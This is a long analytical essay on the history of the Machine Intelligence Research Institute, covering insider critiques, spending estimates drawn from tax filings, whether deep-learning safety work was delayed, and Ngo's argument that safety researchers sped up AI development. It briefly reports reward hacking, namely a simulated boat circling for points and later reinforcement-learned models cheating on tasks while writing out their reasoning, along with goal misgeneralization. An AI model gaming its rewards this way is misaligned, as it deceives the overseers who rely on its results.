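Academic reviewers might have caught some of the institute's overconfidence, but before 2012 they were unlikely to recommend neural networks, and many would have advised dropping the subject. Legg told TIME that he used to bring up the prospect of general AI to see how people reacted, since many found it "completely bonkers". One LessWrong reader remembers Jürgen Schmidhuber as the only expert in the interviews who expected general AI within our lifetime. Legg expected it too, so this is an exaggeration, but it gives an idea of how the academics answered.

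### Mathematicians and Kosoy's list

MIRI looked for people who were good at mathematics, and they naturally preferred mathematical problems. Vladimir Slepnev, who discovered the argument behind FairBot, joined MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) as a research associate, hoping to do the mathematics of decision theory. He found less mathematics than he wanted and a flood of emails about saving the world, and he left the program later that year. He now calls agent foundations an "extremely fun" field but doesn't think it has much to do with the safety of the AIs that companies are developing.

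Recruiting of this kind probably helped sustain the research direction, but it does not explain how that direction was chosen, because Yudkowsky had settled on the need for a provable design before most of the mathematicians arrived. Christiano also had the right background for MIRI's workshops and did well at them, but he went on to study neural networks.

Kosoy, who worked on agent foundations with MIRI's support, has given the most detailed account of MIRI's problems from inside. She thinks it had something of an echo chamber, a bias toward its founder's ideas, too little engagement with earlier research because of hubris, a habit of "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers", and poor organization. She mostly avoided saying this while MIRI was paying her. She stressed that nobody there had pressured her to keep quiet, and that it is uncomfortable to criticize the people who pay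 you. If other researchers felt the same way, MIRI heard less criticism from its own staff than it should have.

Kosoy's list is not a complaint about neglecting neural networks, and every item on it could be fixed within the same program. She believes that any serious approach to alignment needs the broad goals of agent foundations, and she wants a community with its own conferences and training that combines mathematical theory with experiments designed to test it. She faults MIRI for doing much less of this work than it could have, and for then declaring defeat in a way that made others think the whole approach was doomed.

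### The plan for a small team

Wei Dai (2013) made a more basic criticism in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, objecting to the plan for a small group to build Friendly AI. He quoted Shulman's defense that a small team could hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Dai replied that a Friendly AI design would contain many philosophical assumptions, such as those about values and decisions, and that some might become permanent once the AI was in charge. He saw no reason to expect one team to solve a whole set of philosophical problems to that standard when philosophers had not fully solved any significant one in centuries of work.

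Yudkowsky answered that the true solutions to such problems should fit on a page or less once people cleared up their confusion. Dai pointed out that whether P equals NP, a famous problem in computer science, has a yes-or-no answer and is still hard. Yudkowsky also thought the record of other philosophers was weak evidence about how he would do. Those who could not agree about free will seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures", and the only person he named as comparable was Gary Drescher, who had independently reached the same view of free will. Dai was afraid that Yudkowsky would solve the problems incorrectly and believe he had solved them, and he had already written several posts about holes in Yudkowsky's theory of ethics. He wasn't worried that the institute would fail and waste its donors' money.

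Christiano disagreed with Dai. He doubted that anyone had to settle these questions before human-level AI arrived, because people might build machines that kept their owners in control and left time for further thought. He asked for one example of a philosophical problem that could not wait. Dai could not name one that applied to every design, because he thought each design would raise its own.

In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, Dai considered the reply that researchers should investigate the plan first and decide later whether to carry it out. That approach works only if the researchers can be trusted to stop. Dai also complained that people at MIRI often ignored his criticisms, though Yudkowsky debated him at length in this case, and MIRI invited him to a workshop.

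Dai returned to the subject in 2026, after Ngo praised the early rationalists' intellectual clarity in *What just happened?*. Dai objected that this clarity had included a plan for a small team, possibly with just one philosopher, to build a self-improving Friendly AI. He added that if Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more money in 2016, the money would have funded an attempt at this.

Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had the plan in 2016. Dai cited MIRI's stated plan from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction until much later, and a conversation with Jessica Taylor, who worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Taylor told him sometime after 2016 that MIRI was trying to recruit people for a serious push toward general AI. Dai granted that by 2016 MIRI was moving away from an AI that would carry out humanity's wishes in general, toward a more limited one that would perform a single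 decisive act. Another commenter doubted the account because Yudkowsky has said that he did his crying in 2015, when he apparently realized that the situation was hopeless.

MIRI certainly still had the plan in 2013. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, a LessWrong discussion from that year, someone replying on MIRI's behalf defined success "most obviously as actually constructing an FAI". At the October 2013 meeting, Karnofsky treated it as an open question whether MIRI should build its own AI or mainly publish research for others to use. The evidence for 2016 is weaker, consisting of a secondhand report and the absence of a retraction. However, MIRI began searching for a replacement for gradient descent in 2017, which fits the plan better than it fits a purely academic program.

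Ngo thought it was more important that the plan "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand agents, and failing at that did little harm, whereas other groups had put money and computing power into systems they did not understand. This is a fair defense of MIRI's caution, but not of MIRI's judgment about what a small team could do.

### After the field changed its mind

The two explanations are hard to tell apart before 2012 because they predict nearly the same opinions about neural networks. After that, most of the field changed its mind, and anyone whose doubts had come from the field should have done the same. Many LessWrong readers did. They had voted Cannell down in 2010 but gave his 2015 article 188 points. By 2013 even MIRI's director expected machine learning to play a large part in general AI.

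MIRI's research changed much less than its leaders' forecasts, and in 2017 it looked for an alternative to neural networks. Fashion cannot explain this, because neural networks were fashionable by then. Most of the explanation is an older requirement that the people building an AI understand its design, together with the hope, at least in 2013, that MIRI would build the AI itself. Both came from Yudkowsky and a few people around him, and mainstream AI researchers had never shared them.

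The period therefore explains most of the poor forecast about neural networks, but very little of the assumptions about a small team, modest hardware and the need for proof. Deference, mathematical taste and weak outside criticism probably helped those assumptions last, but the evidence is mainly the testimony of insiders, who disagree about which habit did the damage. Dai attributes much of it to people in general being bad at strategy and philosophy, and notes that Karnofsky was also wrong about AI for years. The wider community is less to blame than the institute. Legg, Cannell and Dai all raised their objections where the community could see them, but did not persuade the few people who set MIRI's research agenda.

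## How much work was delayed, and whether earlier work would have helped

A critic who claims that MIRI's choices delayed safety research on deep learning has to show that the institute's effort was large enough to make a difference, that neural networks were good enough to study at the time, and that nobody else would have done the work just as soon. Tax filings give a rough idea of the size of that effort.

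### The institute's effort in dollars and years

ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists what the institute told the US tax authorities it spent each year from 2010.

| Year | Total spending | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $645,000 | $201,000 |
| 2011 | $956,000 | $321,000 |
| 2012 | $1,314,000 | $428,000 |
| 2013 | $702,000 | $301,000 |
| 2014 | $948,000 | $438,000 |
| 2015 | $1,653,000 | $629,000 |
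| Total | $6.2 million | $2.3 million |

The filings don't separate research from everything else, so any estimate of how much research MIRI did is partly guesswork. In 2014 and 2015 MIRI's executive directors earned about $67,000 a year and Yudkowsky a little over $100,000. The $2.3 million would pay for about 33 person-years at an average of $70,000 a year. If half of that was research, MIRI did about 17 person-years of research in six years. This fits the size of its research staff, which was three at the end of 2014 and about six in the spring of 2016.

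The institute was even smaller before 2010. *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong reader's review of the earlier filings, reports that it had only about $32,000 at the end of 2004. The institute paid Yudkowsky throughout the next five years, though he spent much of that time writing essays on rationality. Counting five to ten person-years for him and the others who did some research brings the total for 2005 to 2015 to about 25 person-years. If the institute spent as much in each of the five earlier years as it did in 2010, which is probably an overestimate, the total cost was $6.2 million + 5 × $0.645 million = $9.4 million.

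Much of this came before the image-recognition result of 2012, too early for critics to fairly fault MIRI for not studying deep networks. From 2012 to 2015 MIRI spent $4.6 million, including $1.8 million on pay, which by the same method comes to about 13 person-years of research.

### The field it might have joined

Nobody seems to have carefully counted the safety researchers in 2017. The 2016 and 2017 papers on machine learning safety in an earlier table, excluding those on adversarial examples, had 20 authors in total, many of whom mostly worked on other things. So 20 full-time researchers is a fair guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

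*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2023, which its author considered plausible "if we're counting generously". The author guessed that at least 100,000 people were doing research on machine learning, or about 300 for every safety researcher. At OpenAI, about seven of some 400 employees worked on the team that studied how to align more capable models.

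The loss was tiny if we measure it by how long a field of 300 people would take to do the same work. A field that size would do 13 person-years of work in about 16 days, and the full 25 in a month.

That arithmetic counts only the work early researchers do themselves, but they also train people and give newcomers something to build on. If the field grew from 20 people in 2017 to 300 in 2023, it grew by about 57 percent a year (20 × 1.57⁶ ≈ 300). If an earlier start had put the field a year ahead on this curve, it would have had about 470 people in 2023 and would have done about 380 more person-years of work by then, nearly 30 times what MIRI could have done itself.

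The size of the delay depends almost entirely on what made the field grow. If early papers drew people in, a small group that started in 2013 could have mattered a lot. If people joined because AI had become impressive and donors and companies had started paying for safety research, the field would have grown much as it did. The second explanation probably accounts for most of the growth, since GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT came out after 2017 and no earlier safety paper could have produced them. The first also has some support. According to the same essay, OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers in 2023 but couldn't find enough good ones.

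The field is certainly much larger in 2026, and so are its budgets. ProPublica lists the Future of Life Institute's 2024 spending as $17.4 million, nearly three times what MIRI spent from 2010 to 2015. But the people in the field are harder to count, because it is no longer obvious whom to include. Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, thinks there is no real division between safety research and capabilities research. Ngo agrees, but draws a much darker conclusion from it.

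By most estimates, alignment needs more work than anyone has done so far. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 post that compares safety research with other large projects by person-years, rates the problem as harder than the steam engine and probably easier than the Apollo program. Its author guesses that the field is 10 to 20 percent of the way there. If that is roughly right, 13 person-years of MIRI's own labor could not have changed the outcome unless they had gone into unusually fruitful work.

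### What people could have done, and when

| Line of research | What it needed | When that existed | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | A trained classifier and backpropagation | 1990s for handwritten digits, 2012 for photographs | 2013 |
| Interpreting image networks | A network that recognizes photographs well | 2012 | 2013 |
| Human feedback in games and simulations | Deep reinforcement learning | 2013 to 2015 | 2017 |
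| Human feedback on language models | Transformers trained on a lot of text | 2018 | 2019 |
| Interpreting language models | The same | 2018 | About 2021 |

In most rows the gap is one to four years, so there was little room for delay. Machine learning researchers looked inside image networks almost at once, so nobody had to wait for a safety researcher to do it.

A graduate student with an ordinary computer could have discovered adversarial examples ten or fifteen years before Szegedy's group did. The search method that fooled the networks of 2013 also works on small networks that read handwritten digits, and banks were using such networks on checks in the 1990s. Finding adversarial examples would have been a good experiment for Yudkowsky in 2008, because they demonstrate what he was warning about.

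It is much less clear that finding it sooner would have led to a solution. Machine learning researchers took up the problem after 2013 with far more people and money than MIRI ever had. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, still lists adversarial robustness among challenges that nobody has fully solved. A few more years of work by a few more people would probably not have solved it.

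Christiano's history is the best evidence on human feedback. He published his first post on the idea in 2015, and he recounts the rest in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). He joined OpenAI full time in 2017 and planned to move quickly from games to language, which he considered the most important place to study the method. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, who later led the work on the first GPT model, helped him build a prototype on a kind of language network that transformers soon replaced. The prototype didn't look good enough to scale up. A team under Geoffrey Irving finished the first real version in 2019, after building a lot of software for handling large language models while others at OpenAI built GPT-2.

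People tried the most useful version in 2017, and the networks were too weak. Researchers could have run the experiments with simulated robots and Atari games in 2015, but two extra years of those would not have produced a language model that could follow instructions. At best, a few more people would have been ready to use transformers when they arrived. Christiano adds that most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments, so an earlier demonstration that it was practical would have changed some minds.

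The case that research was delayed is strongest for interpretability. Krizhevsky trained the 2012 image network on two graphics cards, so a small nonprofit could have afforded to study a network like it. The work is slow and conceptual, which would have suited MIRI's mathematicians better than engineering. A few machine learning researchers looked inside their networks, but the subject was not popular. Ngo, who admires the early work of Olah's team on tracing the circuits inside networks, says it is hard to remember now how attached the field was to treating a network as a black box. A group that cared about transparency for its own sake could have made a difference between 2013 and 2017. MIRI cared about it more than almost anyone, but looked for it in new designs instead of in neural networks.

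In 2016 MIRI had only one researcher with much practical experience of machine learning. To do safety research on deep learning, it would have had to hire different people and compete with Google for them.

### Who was staying away, and why

Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's manner had made some researchers dismissive of the subject or afraid to be associated with it. Critics who blame MIRI for delay have to rely heavily on this effect, because so little work was lost directly. But a good deal of evidence suggests that mainstream researchers would have avoided the subject anyway.

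DeepMind is the most telling case. It had money, a co-founder who had been warning about superhuman AI since before the company existed, and no need of anyone's permission, but Legg's safety team still had trouble recruiting. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, someone who joined the company's communications and policy staff in 2018 wrote that when a journalist asked a researcher about the risk of extinction, the approved answer was that such alarmism came from science fiction and wasn't useful. The same person said that it took months of internal lobbying before staff could speak about the risk more openly, and that the resistance came from middle managers who didn't think advanced AI was close, not from the top.

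The two groups also had trouble understanding each other. Ngo writes that machine learning researchers thought of an AI's goal as a reward function, a formula that scores its behavior. This view did not account for telling an AI what to do in English, which is how more than a billion people now use AI. He thinks some of the researchers were also looking for reasons to reject arguments that would have disrupted their careers.

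*Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a LessWrong reply to Ngo, gives a simpler explanation. New theories rarely displace old ones until an experiment contradicts the old one, and in this case the theory came long before the experiments. The Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether before Einstein proposed special relativity, whereas Yudkowsky described AIs with strange goals many years before any AI could pursue a goal at all. On this account, the evidence that convinced people came mostly after 2024, when models trained by reinforcement learning began to cheat on their tasks and write out their reasoning as they did so.

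This explains the indifference well but only partly defends MIRI. If experiments were what persuaded people, the field lacked them in 2013, though small ones were possible. The simulated boat that drove in circles for points came out of a few researchers' ordinary work in 2016, and it did more to explain reward hacking than many pages of argument had. Still, it did not draw many people into the field. Researchers' own indifference seems to have been the bigger constraint until about 2020, and MIRI's style probably made it somewhat worse.

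### Ngo's opposite charge

Everything so far assumes that more work on neural networks, sooner, would have been good. Ngo has come to doubt it.

Ngo's first complaint is about the large effort he once put into restating safety researchers' ideas so that machine learning researchers would accept them. He now thinks that he and Open Philanthropy should have given the mainstream much less attention. He found the process slow and the objections often petty, and he thinks the ideas sometimes came out worse. One example is "goal misgeneralization", the machine learning name for what MIRI's researchers had called a failure of inner alignment. The new name implies that there is a correct way to extend a goal from the training examples to new situations, and that the AI got it wrong. The older worry was that the examples do not determine any one correct way. Ngo thinks that such ideas needed time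 to develop before outsiders criticized them, though he grants that machine learning researchers are good at making people be precise.

Ngo may be right about this, but his point is about whose approval to seek and doesn't count against experimenting on neural networks. He praises Owain Evans, whose group does surprising experiments on language models, and Olah's early work. His argument doesn't imply that it would have been a mistake for MIRI to study the internals of an image network in 2013.

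His second complaint is much more serious. In *What just happened?* he argues that safety researchers set out to advance safety faster than capabilities but did the reverse, and that they played a major part in building the most powerful AI systems. He calls this pattern of people producing the opposite of what they say they want "pessimization", and traces it through three companies.

OpenAI's first GPT model was mainly Radford and Sutskever's project. Amodei then pushed to make the next ones much larger, partly on the grounds that safety researchers needed a model good enough to talk to about human values. Irving, who agreed, remembers struggling to get the models to follow instructions until the team thought, "let's just make the language models stronger". Amodei later led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 graphics processors. Meanwhile Schulman, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, was working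 on WebGPT, which let a model look things up online. Several researchers joined because they cared about safety and thought a model that could check facts would be more honest. WebGPT became the basis of ChatGPT, which a member of the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

DeepMind paid little attention to the first two GPT models because its leaders expected intelligence to come from agents acting in simulated worlds. Irving, who joined from OpenAI and knew how large its unreleased models were, persuaded his new colleagues that language mattered more than they had thought. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. Hassabis, who had expected that approach to be too simple to work, said afterward, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

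Anthropic's first paper introduced a general assistant as a "laboratory for alignment". Ngo points out that no such assistant existed yet, so the researchers had to invent one, the forerunner of Claude, to have something to align. An essay in the magazine Reboot makes a similar criticism from outside the field, that people who set out to prevent human extinction ended up "building a product that people will pay for".

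Much of this rests on Ngo's memory and on books by two journalists, Mallaby and Karen Hao. Mallaby lists Christiano among those who favored making the models larger, but Christiano told Ngo that he had opposed it. Hao thinks that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, which Ngo doubts because computers were getting cheaper anyway. Ngo had also cited OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws as an example of Amodei failing to hold anything back. He withdrew that claim after readers replied that the company had kept the results private for about six months. One reader had heard that Amodei opposed publishing them at all.

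Ngo claims that people whose work keeps having the opposite of its intended effect shouldn't be trusted with a great deal of power, though he doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

### Christiano's defense

Christiano had answered much of this in early 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. He thinks researchers have to try the simple solution before they can study where it fails. Nobody was going to take an objection to human feedback seriously while the method was untested. The more ambitious proposals also needed the same parts as human feedback. In one of them, debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and researchers can't build that until they know how to train an AI on a person's judgments.

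He also thinks the method did little to speed up AI, because companies could have trained a chatbot almost as well by having it imitate good conversations, and someone else would have developed human feedback once there was money in it. He guesses that his work from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He also guesses that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days (0.3 percent of three years is about three days).

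Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this very hard to believe. He thought human feedback was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had been available for well over a year without causing similar excitement. He estimated that ChatGPT led to around $10 billion in extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because it was a free chatbot that anybody could use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models already were. He thought people would find out within months, when GPT-4 appeared if not before. The same exchange, which continues under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, includes a guess that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion. Habryka's $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of that total, a large share for one product.

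Ngo sides with Habryka. Ngo's best evidence is OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, its first commercial use of human feedback on a language model. Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This result counts against Christiano only if the larger model had already been trained on good examples, as Ngo believes it had. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organization METR, pointed out that the small model was trained on the preferences of the same kind of people who then judged it, so the result probably exaggerates the benefit of human feedback. Ngo first said this made little difference, but later conceded that it could greatly reduce the measured benefit. He is more bothered that Christiano wrote a defense of the method without discussing this result.

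The case about scale seems stronger than the case about human feedback. Amodei and Irving wanted larger language models when many of their colleagues didn't, and at DeepMind one safety researcher's arrival apparently changed the company's direction. A company with a half-usable chatbot would have tried human feedback before long. One commenter who largely disagreed with Ngo put the safety community's total effect at no more than two to four years. Christiano's estimate of a few days covers only his own part, so both could be right.

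Christiano also argues, as safety researchers often did in those years, that holding back makes the eventual jump larger. If people delay using a technique while computers keep improving, whoever finally uses it will have far more computing power, and AI will improve abruptly. Researchers call the unused potential an "overhang". Christiano would rather the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because spending would then have less room to grow suddenly. Ngo answers that safety researchers applied this reasoning to whatever they were working on. One group used it to justify better algorithms, another more investment and a third more public attention. Each assumed that something else would keep progress slow, which would not hold if all three succeeded.

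Lukas Finnveden, in the comments, thought that Ngo had misread the argument. On his reading, powerful AI does come sooner, but progress is slower once AI is dangerous, when safety research is most valuable, because there are fewer chips then. This position is coherent, but it depended on the early push leaving later investment roughly unchanged, and in the boom that followed ChatGPT, companies built chips and data centers at an extraordinary rate. Another commenter complained that hardware now looks likely to grow fastest when AI starts improving itself, which is close to the worst possible timing.

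The claim that rationalists delayed safety research and the claim that safety researchers sped up AI development both assume that a few dozen people could move the whole field by years. A reader who finds it believable that Irving changed DeepMind's direction should also find it believable that three or four people studying the internals of neural networks in 2013 would have changed the course of safety research. Someone who thinks companies would have built chatbots at about the same time whatever safety researchers did has less reason to think that MIRI's absence from deep learning made much difference.

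### Replies to Ngo

Marks took the argument personally because he agreed that he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano. He asked whether those choices had made things worse. Progress on alignment will always make AI easier to sell, he wrote, because many of the defects that customers notice are alignment failures. He also argued that things could have gone worse, since today's models could do a great deal of damage but mostly don't, and they reason in language that people can read. Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected, but attributed most of that to luck.

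Ray Arnold, who works with Habryka on LessWrong, argued that companies will fix the problems they can see, because those problems cost them money. If safety researchers solve them early, companies reach the next stage sooner, leaving no more time than before for the problems that nobody can see yet. On this view, early work gains time only on problems whose solutions have no commercial value. Finnveden and others have doubted that problems separate so neatly, and one reply was that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on without being obvious enough to make the world stop until it is solved. Arnold's argument supports MIRI's work in principle, because no company was going to pay for its mathematics. It also favors work on interpretability in 2013 over work on human feedback in 2015.

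Withholding ideas can hurt the researchers who do it. Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group in Prague, wrote that in early 2023 his colleagues saw several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them room to write out their thoughts. The group didn't publish these ideas and kept working on theory. They got no credit for that, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money for the next few years.

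One reader recalled that Yudkowsky had praised a 2020 human feedback paper. In it, Christiano's team trained models to summarize text and measured how the summaries got worse when training pushed too hard on the predicted reward. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been pleased by this measurement, which he said was unprecedented at the time. Ngo said this made him somewhat more inclined to think that the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

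### Whether Christiano and Amodei were right

Ngo thinks Christiano has turned out to be right about both prosaic AI and gradual progress. Amodei was right that larger networks would keep improving, though he and Leike expected general AI to have arrived by now. The people who argued with MIRI in 2013 and 2016 predicted the kind of AI and the way it would develop much better than MIRI did.

Some people now think they were also right about safety. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. A month later David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. *Have we already lost?*, written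 in April 2026, says that improvised, experimental methods have worked for longer than some people expected. It also says that plans relying on Anthropic are more plausible than before, because the company has kept up with OpenAI despite having less computing power.

The Transformer article disagrees, and so does the post on Windows on Theory. The post argues that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but that the improvement is too slow for what is now at stake. That view is probably the fairest reading of the evidence so far. It supports the bet on experiments with real systems, but leaves open whether the method will work for systems much more capable than people, the only case MIRI claimed to address.

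MIRI's mathematics has gained much less from the past decade. Even Slepnev, who first found the argument behind FairBot, sees little connection between such results and today's AIs. Ngo disagrees, and now works on agent foundations in the hope of using it to align neural networks. When a skeptic suggested that intelligence may be too messy for a theory like those in physics, Ngo answered that motion looked messy before Newton, and life before Darwin. He is right about both, but many other messy subjects still have no such theory. In 2017, Dewey could not find a case of such a theory helping with a real AI system, and Ngo doesn't offer one either.
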